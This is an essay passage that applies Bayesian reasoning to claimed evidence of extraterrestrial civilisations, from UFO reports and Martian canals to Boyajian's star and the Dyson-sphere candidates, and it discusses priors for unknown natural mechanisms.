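Investigators have found more or less plausible ordinary explanations for perhaps 95% of reports. The sceptic Michael Shermer argues that every science has a similar unexplained residue, and that more work would explain the remaining reports. Lane objects with an analogy in which 95% of the balls drawn from a bin are white and a passing cloud hides the colour of the others. We can infer that the hidden balls are white too only if the cloud is equally likely to hide a ball of any colour. An alien craft would presumably be harder to identify than a balloon,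 so unexplained reports may differ from explained ones.

Lane is right that the explained reports do not refute the hypothesis, but goes too far in concluding that they are irrelevant to it. They show that ordinary causes produce many reports of strange craft. Suppose 1,000 reports all have ordinary causes, and 5% contain too little information for anyone to identify the cause. Investigators will be left with 50 unexplained reports. Fifty unexplained reports are therefore evidence for aliens only if we would expect fewer from ordinary causes alone.

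Nobody knows how many unexplained reports witnesses' mistakes would leave. Kipping and Wright's objection applies here, because measuring how often witnesses err would require a sky that certainly has no alien craft in it. Researchers could get a partial answer by flying balloons and drones and counting how many of the resulting reports investigators fail to explain, but this would miss mistakes about things nobody had staged. Lane defends witnesses by citing research that people are usually accurate if they are confident soon after an event and have not been asked leading questions. This is a reason to take good reports seriously, but an error rate that is low for ordinary events may still be high compared with the rate of alien visits.

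#### Secret aircraft and the passage of time

Lane also argues that secret military technology becomes a less probable explanation if decades pass and no country turns out to have owned the craft, because such secrets eventually come out. Lane imagines an event that only secret technology or aliens could explain, and initially gives secret technology a probability of 99%. If such a secret is certain to come out within 30 years, and is equally likely to do so in any of them, it has a one in three chance of still being hidden after 20. Lane multiplies 99% by one third to get 33%, and gives the remaining 67% to aliens.

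The calculation is mistaken. Twenty years without any country revealing a secret aircraft make secret technology three times less probable relative to aliens. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of secret technology therefore fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and the probability of aliens rises from 1% to about 3%. That probability would be lower if we allowed for errors by the witnesses or their instruments, because the lack of a revelation doesn't make such errors less probable.

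#### Advanced visitors who are easy to see

Smith and Stocks object in *The Ufological Paradox* that the reported behaviour doesn't fit the supposed technology. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space could observe Earth with tiny probes or from the edge of the solar system, yet the reports describe close encounters, chases and crashes. Defenders of the extraterrestrial explanation sometimes compare the visitors to biologists studying wildlife, but biologists use remote sensors to avoid disturbing the animals. A rule against interfering with us would explain why the visitors hide, but not the reported abductions.

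Lane answers that spies make mistakes too, that some sightings may be deliberate, and that even a very advanced mind may rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail. This would be a poor defence of all the reports, because it adds a new excuse for each kind of behaviour. It works better for Lane's own hypothesis, which requires only a few sightings to be genuine, so the reports of crashes and abductions can be errors or inventions. But if visitors are seen only when their concealment fails, and it rarely fails, genuine sightings are a very small share of the reports, so the prior for each report is also very low.

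## What past anomalies turned out to be

One can ask how earlier anomalies turned out instead of estimating how many civilisations exist. Several times since the nineteenth century, people have suggested that extraterrestrials caused an unusual observation, and nobody has yet confirmed such a suggestion. Some people treat this record as good evidence that the next anomaly will be natural too, while others think it shows only how scientists classify what they don't understand. To judge between these views, we need to know how astronomers settled each case.

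### Errors of perception and human interference

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of dark lines on Mars. He called them *canali*, which can mean "channels", but English speakers took it to mean "canals". Percival Lowell, an American, founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894 and mapped hundreds of the lines. He thought they were too straight, and met too neatly, to be natural. He believed that Mars was drying out and that its inhabitants had dug canals to bring water from the polar caps.

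The straight lines on Lowell's map of Mars were an optical illusion. His argument would have been fair if the map had been accurate, because no known natural process produces a planet-wide network of straight lines. In 1903 Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans described an experiment in which English schoolboys copied pictures of Mars that contained no canals. Boys who sat too far away to make out the small details often joined them into straight lines. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through a larger telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had drawn canals. The Mariner 4 spacecraft photographed craters in 1965, and later spacecraft mapped the whole planet without finding the network.

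BLC1 was a real signal produced by technology. The Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded it on 29 April 2019 while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was a narrowband signal near 982 MHz, and its frequency drifted slowly, as it might if the transmitter were on a moving planet. It also seemed to appear only when the telescope pointed at the star, which is how searchers usually distinguish a distant source from local interference.

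In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for similar signals and found dozens, at frequencies related to those of the clock oscillators in common electronic devices. They concluded that local signals had mixed to produce a new frequency, and that this interference had happened to come and go in step with the telescope's pointing. The explanation is convincing because of the similar signals, without which it would have been a guess.

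Astronomers have also made the opposite mistake and taken human technology for a natural object. In January 1989 a team in Chile recorded light from supernova 1987A, the remains of an exploded star, that seemed to flicker 1,969 times a second. Astronomers expected the explosion to have left a neutron star, an extremely dense object about the size of a city, so the team announced that it had found a pulsar, a neutron star that appears to flash as it spins. No known pulsar rotated even half as fast, and theorists began to work out what kind of matter could hold together at that speed. Small changes in the flicker suggested a companion about as massive as Jupiter. A year later the discoverers traced the signal to a television camera on the telescope.

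Nobody had attributed the false pulsar to aliens, so it doesn't count as a failed alien explanation. But it shows that people can accept a natural explanation too easily when they expect it.

### Pulsars and fast radio bursts

The first real pulsar was much harder to explain. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a research student at Cambridge, noticed radio pulses that came from a fixed position in the sky and repeated every 1.34 seconds. No known star did this. Her group nicknamed the source LGM-1, for "Little Green Men". Bell Burnell later wrote that "we had no proof that it was an entirely natural radio emission" (quoted in Scientific American's *No E.T. Life Yet?*).

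If aliens were sending the pulses from a planet, the planet's orbit around its star would make them arrive alternately early and late. Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, checked for this and found only the variation that Earth's own motion should cause. In December Bell found a second pulsing source in another part of the sky. This was strong evidence against aliens, because two civilisations were unlikely to have chosen the same odd way of signalling to Earth at the same time.

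When Hewish, Bell and their colleagues published the discovery of pulsars in 1968, they suggested that the pulses came from a vibrating white dwarf or neutron star. The source was a neutron star, but it was not vibrating. Thomas Gold argued that it was spinning and sweeping a beam past Earth like a lighthouse, in which case the spin should gradually slow. Astronomers soon measured this slowing in the pulsar in the Crab Nebula. They had not identified a neutron star before, but theorists had proposed them in the 1930s, and explaining the pulses required no new law of physics.

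Vidal and colleagues mention two other suspicions from the 1960s. Nikolai Kardashev thought two strong radio sources might be artificial, but they turned out to be quasars, the bright centres of galaxies where matter falls towards a giant black hole. Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan considered whether Phobos, a moon of Mars, was an artificial satellite, because its orbit seemed odd. Better measurements and tides explained the orbit, and spacecraft photographs showed that Phobos is a cratered rock.

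Fast radio bursts, flashes that last a few thousandths of a second, are a more recent case that astronomers have only partly settled. Nearly all of them come from other galaxies. In 2017 Manasvi Lingam and Avi Loeb proposed that some were beams that civilisations used to push enormous light sails. They calculated that the best frequencies for pushing a sail were similar to those of the bursts, and that the transmitter would need to be about the size of a rocky planet. Vidal and colleagues suspect that the idea was influenced by Breakthrough Starshot, a human project to send small sails to another star.

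In *Fast Radio Bursts and SETI's High Bar for Evidence*, published in Air & Space, the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch suggested that a good candidate for an alien signal would be neither highly regular nor completely random, and would occupy a narrow range of frequencies. He thought the bursts met the first condition and, to some degree, the second, but he reported that most experts expected a natural explanation.

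On 28 April 2020 radio telescopes detected a similar burst from a magnetar in our own galaxy. A magnetar is a neutron star with an exceptionally strong magnetic field. Satellites recorded X-rays from the same object at almost the same moment. This was good evidence that magnetars can produce such bursts, and showed that natural sources can pass Schulze-Makuch's test.

But the magnetar's burst was weaker than those astronomers had detected from other galaxies, and it didn't prove that every burst has the same kind of source. One repeating source lies in a cluster of very old stars, where a young magnetar would be surprising. Astronomers also disagree about how a magnetar produces the radio waves, and about whether the sources that seem to burst only once differ from those that repeat. The light-sail explanation has lost most of its appeal because a known type of object can produce similar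 bursts, but astronomers haven't explained all of them.

### Boyajian's star

Volunteers examining data from the Kepler space telescope noticed that the star KIC 8462852 sometimes dimmed very strangely. It is now better known as Boyajian's star, after the astronomer Tabetha Boyajian, who led the first study of it. Kepler observed the star from 2009 to 2013, and for most of that time its brightness hardly changed. Around day 800 of the mission, its brightness fell by 15% in a smooth, lopsided dip that lasted almost a week. Nearly two years later, the star went through 80 days of irregular dips, the deepest about 22%. A planet the size of Jupiter would block only about 0.4% of its light.

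The usual explanations for the dimming of Tabby's star didn't fit. Young stars often dim irregularly because dust left over from their formation passes in front of them, but Tabby's star is not young. Warm dust near the star should also have produced extra infrared light, but Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star* that two infrared telescopes found none. A faint star in the same part of Kepler's image could explain dips of only about 3%.

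The star was also fading slowly between the dips. It lost about 0.3% of its brightness a year during Kepler's first three years, then 2.5% in six months. *A Search for Analogs of KIC 8462852 (Boyajian's Star)* (2021) cites a study of old photographic plates at Harvard that found the star had been fading for a century. Other astronomers doubted that the plates were reliable enough, but Kepler's measurements were strong evidence of the recent fading.

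#### Why astronomers considered a megastructure

Jason Wright and his colleagues had been working out how to recognise a huge artificial structure, or megastructure, passing in front of a star. They wrote that the dips were consistent with a swarm of such structures, and urged astronomers to search for signals and for more stars of this kind. Gilster (2015), in *Why SETI Keeps Looking*, reports that they also listed ten natural causes of odd dips, including rings, debris and dark spots on the star. An object's mass can help to distinguish natural from artificial causes. The planet CoRoT-29b blocks its star's light in an unexplained, lopsided way and would have been a fascinating candidate for a megastructure, but its pull on the star shows that it has the mass of a planet.

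The dips' consistency with a swarm was only weak evidence for one. A swarm whose members can have any size, shape and orbit can produce almost any series of dips, so by the Occam factor argument, the particular dips Kepler recorded were improbable under that hypothesis. The missing infrared counted against a swarm as well as against dust, since both should give off heat.

*Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) criticizes news reports about Boyajian's star for highlighting alien builders and hardly mentioning clumps of dust, although astronomers had known since the 1940s that dust makes some young stars flicker. The criticism is fair, but dust was a less obvious answer than this suggests, because Boyajian's star is not young and no one could detect the heat that dust would give off.

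In *Families of Plausible Solutions to the Puzzle of Boyajian's Star*, Wright and Sigurdsson (2016) compared possible explanations for the star's dimming: a cloud in the outer solar system, interstellar dust, a large disc around another object between us and the star, natural or artificial material orbiting the star, and variation in the star itself. They thought interstellar dust and a disc around another object were the most plausible natural explanations, because the lack of excess infrared light counted against material close to the star.

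#### The colour of the dips

Kepler had measured the star through a single broad filter, so its data could not show whether the dips were deeper in some colours than in others. In 2017 astronomers observed four more dips from the ground, each between 1% and 5%. The dips were deeper in blue light than in red. Small dust grains block more blue light than red, whereas a solid panel blocks both equally. Madurga-Favieres and colleagues also cite nearly simultaneous measurements in five colours that showed a similar difference. Boyajian told The Christian Science Monitor that the data had "a clear signature" of dust.

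This was a fair test because the result could have counted against dust. If the dips had been equally deep in every colour, fine dust would have become less likely and opaque panels more likely. One could still defend the panel explanation by supposing that the panels shed dust, but then the dust would explain the dips and the panels would be unnecessary.

The measurements covered the shallow dips of 2017, so applying them to the much deeper dips that Kepler recorded requires assuming that the causes were the same. The slow fading may have a different cause, perhaps larger grains. *Technosignatures in Transit* (2019) concludes that the colour measurements rule out the megastructure hypothesis, but adds that astronomers had not agreed on a single explanation. Both conclusions seem right, because astronomers can know that dust blocks the light without knowing where the dust came from.

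#### Where the dust may come from

The leading explanation is now a family of comets or fragments of a larger body that break up near the star. Astronomers found that dust spread along a very elongated orbit could block the light and still give off too little infrared for the telescopes to detect. So the argument that led Wright and Sigurdsson to prefer dust farther away depended on how the dust was arranged. *Sudden extreme obscuration of a Sun-like main-sequence star* (2023) describes a second star, ASASSN-21qj, that began to dim in a similar way. Telescopes did detect extra infrared from that star, which is direct evidence of warm dust. The paper attributes the dust to the breakup of one or more comets.

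Astronomers may have found the object that sends comets close to Boyajian's star. Madurga-Favieres and colleagues discovered that the star dimmed by 1.1% for about 21 hours on 3 September 2019. The dip was smooth and symmetrical, which suggests that a giant planet or a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) passed in front of it. They estimate a mass of about 9.4 Jupiters, but the measurement is only 2.3 standard deviations from zero, so the detection is still tentative.

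The object also looks 60 to 70% too wide for a cool planet of its mass. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star*, propose that it is a planet of normal size with an opaque ring. The ring improves the fit by about 14 units on the usual scale, but it adds two adjustable quantities. A standard penalty for these, which works roughly like the Occam factor, cancels about 13 of those units. The light measurements therefore hardly favour the ring, and the case for it depends mainly on what theorists know about how large such planets can be.

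Socas-Navarro (2026), in *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)*, suggests instead that a body broke apart around the time of the first deep dip and that its fragments return about every 780 days, more spread out each time. The Bayes factor is 44.9 in favour of this explanation over dips at unrelated times. A body with that orbital period should take about 20.5 hours to cross the star, close to the 21 hours observed.

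That Bayes factor probably overstates the support for the idea, because Socas-Navarro first noticed that the dates of the dips nearly lined up and then tested a version of the hypothesis that matched them. In that version, one expected return fell in a gap when nobody was observing the star. Madurga-Favieres and colleagues had also looked for a planet with a 776-day orbit on a date when it should have crossed the star, and had seen nothing.

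### The Dyson-sphere candidates

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for the waste heat of Dyson spheres. It compared each star's brightness at different wavelengths with models of 220,745 combinations of star and partial Dyson sphere, and kept the stars that matched one. It then removed stars in dusty nebulae, faint detections and stars whose images had an obvious problem. Seven candidates remained, all small red stars called M dwarfs, with more infrared than such stars should emit.

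Suazo and colleagues said that brightness measurements alone could hardly prove that a Dyson sphere existed. In their model, a partial sphere looks the same as a thin disc of dust that absorbs the same share of starlight. But dust was also a difficult explanation, because the few M dwarfs with comparable dust discs show signs of youth that these stars lacked.

The infrared might also have come from something behind the stars. The WISE telescope, which measured it, blurs together objects several arc-seconds apart. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources near three candidates. They then took sharper radio images of one, candidate G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), they identified its radio source as the active centre of a distant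 galaxy and detected no radio emission from the star.

Searchers later added three more candidates, H, I and J. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examined older images of all ten candidates, using G to test the method. It also checked whether the infrared from the other nine came from exactly the star's position. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) observed candidates D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope and found that each has a galaxy about one arc-second away that produces the extra infrared.

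| Candidate | Evidence that the infrared comes from a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D and E | The Webb telescope shows the galaxies separately from the stars |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy, and the infrared is centred on it |
| B and C | Strong, from images and the position of the infrared |
| A | Suggestive, from a radio source typical of an active galaxy |
| H and J | Ambiguous |
| F and I | Weak, with no clear galaxy in older images |

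The last row is weak evidence for Dyson spheres. Before the Webb observations, Ren and colleagues had also rated the evidence of contamination as weak for D and E, and both turned out to have a galaxy almost directly behind them. So the lack of a visible galaxy in the older images is poor evidence that there is none.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few of their candidates, and Zackrisson and colleagues explain why this was wrong. The original estimate gave each star a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000 of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arc-seconds. Suazo and colleagues applied this chance only to the about 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives an expected 2.4 coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the same chance to all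 five million stars gives 60 expected coincidences.

Neither number is a good estimate of how many coincidences should survive the whole selection, because later steps would have removed many of the galaxies. Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint galaxies full of hot dust might account for all the original candidates, although nobody has counted such galaxies at the required brightness. The mistake matters for other searches too, because a search that keeps the strangest seven objects out of five million will also find coincidences that would be very improbable for any single star.

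### What the record proves

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for predicting the next case from a series of past ones. Suppose that some fixed proportion p of anomalies have a cause other than an extraterrestrial civilisation, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally probable at first. If all n cases so far had such a cause, the probability that the next one will too is:

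∫ p<sup>n+1</sup> dp / ∫ p<sup>n</sup> dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If 20 out of 20 past cases did not involve an alien civilisation, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 21/22 that the next one won't either. That leaves 1/22, or about 4.5%, for a civilisation. People often call all 20 cases "natural", but "natural" then has to include errors of perception and human interference.

The answer depends heavily on which cases we include. The table treats Kardashev's two sources as one case. It leaves out fast radio bursts because astronomers have explained only some of them.

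| Cases included | Number | Probability that the next is a civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 |
| The first pulsar, Kardashev's sources and Boyajian's star | 3 | 1/5 |
| The same, with the canals, Phobos and BLC1 | 6 | 1/8 |
| The same, with Dyson-sphere candidates D, E and G | 9 | 1/11 |
| A list of 20 cases | 20 | 1/22 |
| A million radio signals traced to human transmitters | 1,000,000 | About one in a million |

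No row is obviously the right one to use. We can learn a lot about the next radio signal from a million earlier ones, but very little about a star that dims oddly. The list also depends on which observations led people to suggest aliens. The psychologist Christopher French told The Christian Science Monitor that we naturally suspect an intention behind anything odd. If so, the record contains many weak suggestions, and their failure is weaker evidence against a strong one.

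Another problem is that with no cases (the first row), Laplace's rule gives a civilisation a probability of one half, far higher than almost anyone would accept. If we start instead with a prior of 1 in 1,000, as though we had already seen 998 cases with other causes, 20 more such cases lower the probability only to 1 in 1,020. So someone who thinks a civilisation is an unlikely cause of the next anomaly must get most of that confidence from something other than the record of past cases.

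#### Whether the record is circular

A more serious charge is that scientists would have this record even if some of the anomalies had been artificial. Schulze-Makuch worries that we may keep calling signals natural by default whenever they don't fit our expectations of an artificial source. Vidal and colleagues call this attitude "nature-of-the-gaps", and its opposite, crediting aliens with anything we can't explain, "alien-of-the-gaps". They point out that one could propose endless physical mechanisms, so if we had to rule out all of them first, we would never consider a civilisation.

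The charge is correct about any case that people classified as natural only because they had no better idea. If people always do this, the record is certain to contain only natural explanations, whether or not some of the anomalies were alien. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, as in Kipping and Wright's "Experiment A", and the record is not evidence either way.

Scientific American mentions a proposal that a passing comet caused the "Wow!" signal, and says that Occam's razor makes the comet a little more likely than aliens because we know the comet exists. But radio astronomers objected that comets don't emit strongly enough at that frequency and that this one was in the wrong place. A known object is a good explanation only if it could have produced the observation, so the signal belongs among the unexplained cases rather than those with natural explanations.

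Most of the cases in the table are different, because astronomers found positive evidence of the cause. They photographed the surface of Mars, found dozens of signals like BLC1, and measured how pulsars slow down. They also measured the colour of the dips at Boyajian's star and the distances of the galaxies behind candidates D and E. Any of these observations could have turned out differently. A preference for natural explanations also did not stop astronomers from recognising technology. They traced BLC1 and the false pulsar to human equipment, and they identified 2020 SO as a rocket booster.

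This answers the charge for the settled cases, but those cases may not be typical. Suppose that 90 of 100 anomalies are natural and ten are alien, and that astronomers can confirm the cause of 80% of the natural ones but none of the alien ones. They would settle 72 cases, all of them natural, and ten of the 28 unexplained cases, or about 36%, would be alien. Natural explanations would have a perfect record among the settled cases even though a tenth of all the anomalies were alien.

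These numbers are invented, and they assume that aliens never leave evidence we could recognise. A detailed message from another star would contradict that assumption, and so might a structure whose heat the Webb telescope could trace to the star itself. But human technology is easier to confirm than alien technology, because we can compare a suspicious signal with devices we own. The record of past anomalies is therefore better evidence against civilisations we would easily recognise than against those we would not. Candidates F and I should stay among the unexplained cases until somebody takes sharper infrared images.

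## Estimating the prior for an unknown natural mechanism

If sharper infrared images of candidates F and I showed neither a background galaxy nor an ordinary dust disc, the known explanations would have failed, but the cause could still be a natural process that nobody has described. To compare that process with a Dyson sphere, we have to give it a prior even though we cannot say what it is. With a prior of zero, every failure of a known explanation would count as evidence for a civilisation, while with a prior very close to one, hardly any evidence could favour a civilisation.

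### Explanations nobody has thought of

People often argue for an explanation by ruling out its rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford pointed out in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this is reliable only if the true explanation was among those considered, and he used the history of science to show that it often was not. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that every part of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which passed to the child and formed the same part there. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. In a review of the book, Votsis summarises its general claim that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence supported about as well as the ones they held.

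Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes an earlier version of this worry from John Stuart Mill, who supposed that there are probably a thousand more hypotheses, besides those we know, that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

Stanford's argument is about fundamental theories, and *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear where else the argument applies. Physicists may replace general relativity with a theory nobody has imagined, but the new theory would have to make almost the same predictions for ordinary stars, because general relativity's predictions have succeeded so often. Even if such a theory certainly exists, it may have nothing to do with a particular odd flicker or signal. For most anomalies, the more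 relevant unconceived alternatives are new arrangements of familiar matter.

In *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Christopher Cowie quotes the astronomer Karen Meech on Pan, a small moon of Saturn. Meech says that when people first saw Pan's shape, they had never seen anything like it and had no theory of how it had formed. Researchers then reproduced the shape in simulations. Cowie compares Pan to the interstellar object 'Oumuamua, which was also faint and perhaps flat. He says the two are similar in size, but Pan is about 28 kilometres across, roughly 70 times the length usually given for 'Oumuamua, so the parallel is looser than he suggests. Pan still shows that gravity and ice can produce shapes nobody expected.

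The search for microbes beyond Earth has produced more examples. Microbes would count as a natural explanation here, but researchers looking for them also have to rule out processes they may not know about. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Confidence of Life Detection* (2023), describe a Martian meteorite in which a team reported possible traces of ancient microbes in 1996. The team accepted that chemistry could explain each feature separately, but thought it could not explain all of them together. Later studies found ways it could, and one in 2022 attributed the features to reactions between minerals and water. In another case, a team ruled out a non-living origin for layered structures in very old rock from Greenland, and two years later other geologists proposed one.

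Kipping (2026) gives phosphine gas as another example in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*. In 2020, researchers proposed phosphine as a sign of life with no known false positives on rocky planets. By 2024, others had described several ways it could form without life, including one involving volcanoes.

These cases show that a missing explanation can be found within a few years, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the claims for which no alternative ever appeared.

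### The complaint about a blank cheque

Someone who thinks an object is an artefact may object that appeals to unconceived alternatives make a natural origin impossible to refute, because whenever one natural explanation fails, its defenders can say that a better one will come along. Cowie accepts that such appeals protect natural explanations in this way "to some degree". He thinks this is reasonable because scientists have so often found natural explanations that were not available at first, but he denies that a natural explanation always deserves more confidence than its rivals.

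Allowing for unknown natural processes is reasonable, but it leaves open how probable we should consider them. To set a limit, we can give them a definite prior before looking at the observation, and then treat them like any other explanation. If the known explanations fail, the probability of an unknown process will rise, as it should, but we may not go back and raise the prior each time the evidence counts against it. We also have to give the unknown process a likelihood. A process that could produce anything gives each particular observation only a small probability, as does the hypothesis of aliens who could do anything.

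### New mechanisms and new laws

An unknown natural mechanism deserves a far lower prior if it requires a new law than if it works under known ones. Kipping and Wright imagine a single observer who reports that a glass fell up into the sky. We should not immediately reject the theory of gravity, because countless earlier observations support it. A new law has to fit all those observations as well as the new one, while a new arrangement of gas around one star has to fit only what astronomers have measured at that star. The known laws also permit an enormous number of arrangements, and people have studied very few of them.

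Unseen objects and new physical laws have each explained anomalies in planetary motion. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravitation was slightly wrong at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. Its gravity explained Uranus's motion without any change to Newton's law.

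In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same approach on the unexplained motion of Mercury's orbit. He proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, even closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's face, and it became known as Vulcan. Observers searched for it for decades, including during total eclipses, but never confirmed it. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's motion without any extra body.

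Asaph Hall's 1894 proposal also shows how hard it is to find a new law that works. Hall suggested that gravity is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The change was just large enough to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it should also have affected the Moon's motion, and Ernest Brown's calculations of that motion soon ruled it out.

After the success with Neptune, astronomers could reasonably expect to find Vulcan. Suppose an astronomer in 1859 put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of unseen matter over a new law, and thought that each search had an even chance of finding the matter if it existed. Each failed search would halve the odds. After seven failures they would be 99 to 128, slightly in favour of a new law. A low prior for a new law therefore does not prevent its discovery, provided the prior is above zero and the rival explanation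 predicts something people can look for.

The gap between the two priors should be smaller where the known laws have not been tested well. For example, stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can account for. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen matter, but some propose a change to the law of gravity. Such a change is more plausible at the scale of a galaxy than it would be for a falling glass.

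### How far people have explored a field

Cowie argues that our confidence that there are unconceived alternatives should depend on how well we understand the subject. Engineers know roughly what can make a bridge collapse, whereas much of fundamental physics is still unknown. He places small objects from beyond the Solar System between these two cases and concludes that the chance of an unconceived explanation is fairly significant in their case.

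Vickers and colleagues describe a "spectrum of exploration" that runs from subjects where nobody has begun to look for alternatives to subjects where many teams have looked for decades. Their main example is a planet whose air contains a lot of both oxygen and methane. The two gases destroy each other, so something must keep replacing them, and on Earth life does this. Nobody has thought of a way to maintain high levels of both gases without life. In a well-explored subject, that would be strong evidence of life, but Vickers and colleagues think that research into nonliving processes that could produce the same mixture has barely begun. One possible exception is a planet whose interior releases much more methane than Earth's. Such a planet should also give off carbon monoxide, so astronomers could check for that gas. But the check works only if few natural processes remove carbon monoxide,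 which researchers have not explored thoroughly either.

For this reason they criticise a seven-level scale that Green and colleagues proposed in 2021 for reporting possible signs of life. A claim reaches the fourth level when researchers have shown every known non-biological source to be implausible. Reaching this level could justify great confidence after decades of work on the alternatives, but almost none if the work has just started. Gillen's *Ascertaining the Uncertainty in Astrobiology* defines a biosignature as something whose possible non-living causes researchers have "reasonably explored and ruled out".

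People do not always plan for possibilities they have not explored. Vickers, in *Expecting the unexpected in the search for extraterrestrial life* (2020), notes that a 2018 exoplanet research strategy lists "Expect the unexpected" as a general principle, but the 150 pages that follow discuss decisions based on what people expect.

I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, such as the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a new species. The method also gives a rough measure of a field's maturity. Suppose astronomers have explained 1,000 flickering stars, and five of the mechanisms they found account for only one star each. The probability that the next star has a mechanism not yet on their list is then about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. If they have explained only 20 stars, and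 eight mechanisms account for one star each, the estimate is 8 in 20, or 40%.

This estimate of the prior applies before anyone has studied the next star in detail. It is probably too low, because the sample leaves out the stars that astronomers have failed to explain, which are the most likely to have new mechanisms. If no known explanation fits the next star, that fact should enter the calculation through the likelihoods. Raising the prior as well would count the same evidence twice.

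### Kipping and Wright's criterion

Kipping and Wright calculated how low the prior for an unknown process must be before anyone can confidently claim to have found aliens. Suppose an observation has ruled out every known process. Let p be the prior probability that the cause is then an undiscovered natural process or unfamiliar human activity, such as a secret satellite. The only other possibility is aliens, with a probability of 1 − p.

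They then assume that the observation does not favour either of these two possibilities over the other. The odds on aliens after the observation are therefore the same as before it:

odds on aliens = (1 − p) / p

If we want odds of at least O to 1 before announcing a discovery, (1 − p) / p must be greater than O. Multiplying both sides by p gives 1 − p > O × p, and so:

p < 1 / (1 + O)

For odds of 10 to 1, p must be below 9.1%. For odds of 100 to 1, it must be below 0.99%.

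The limit is stricter if the observation has not completely ruled out the known processes. Let B be the odds, after the observation, that no known process is responsible. The condition then becomes:

p < (B − O) / [B × (1 + O)]

If B is 100 and we want odds of 10 to 1 on aliens, p must be below 8.2%. If B is 20, the limit falls to 4.5%, and if B is 10 or less, no value of p is low enough.

Kipping and Wright use unidentified flying objects to show how hard it is to justify a low p. Even if a perfect observer proved that an object was there, the observer's failure to identify it would be a poor reason to put p below 9.1%. The case would be stronger if the object did something that no known thing can do. They stress that anyone who claims to have found aliens is implicitly claiming a low p.

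### When the observation favours aliens over unknown nature

This derivation depends mainly on the assumption that the observation is equally likely whether aliens or an unknown natural process caused it. That is reasonable for a star that dims oddly, but not for a detailed message, which a civilisation is much more likely to send than an unknown natural process is to produce.

Let L be the Bayes factor in favour of aliens over an unknown natural process. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds on aliens are now L × (1 − p) / p. Requiring this to be greater than O gives a more general limit:

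p < L / (L + O)

When L is 1, this reduces to Kipping and Wright's criterion. For each confidence level, the table gives the highest p that allows a claim.

| Bayes factor for aliens over unknown nature (L) | Limit on p for odds of 10 to 1 | Limit on p for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

With an L of 100, someone could start 90% confident that an unknown natural process caused whatever known ones cannot explain, and still reach odds of more than 10 to 1 in favor of aliens. The prior therefore does not always have to be below 9.1%. An observation that fits unknown nature better than it fits aliens lowers the limit, as the first row shows.

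Kipping and Wright could answer that p already allows for this. When they discuss particular searches, they ask how probable an unknown process is for that kind of observation, and they think p would be very low for a detailed message. On this reading the criterion is correct, but p is the general prior for unknown processes after it has been adjusted for the kind of thing observed. Either approach works as long as we do not count the message twice, by lowering p because of it and then multiplying by L. Keeping L separate makes it easier to see how much of a claim depends on the evidence and how much on a general opinion about how complete science is.

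### All four explanations together

The table gives illustrative priors for all four candidate explanations. They make a new mechanism 990 times more probable than a new law and 110 times more probable than a civilisation, though nobody knows the real prior for a civilisation. Suppose astronomers record either an odd flicker or a signal that encodes the first ten prime numbers.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the flicker | Probability after the flicker | Likelihood of the primes | Probability after the primes |
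|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known process or error | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 8.3% | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.01% |
| Unknown mechanism under known laws | 0.099 | 0.01 | 90.8% | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.1% |
| Unknown law | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09% | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.001% |
| Civilisation | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.01 | 98.9% |

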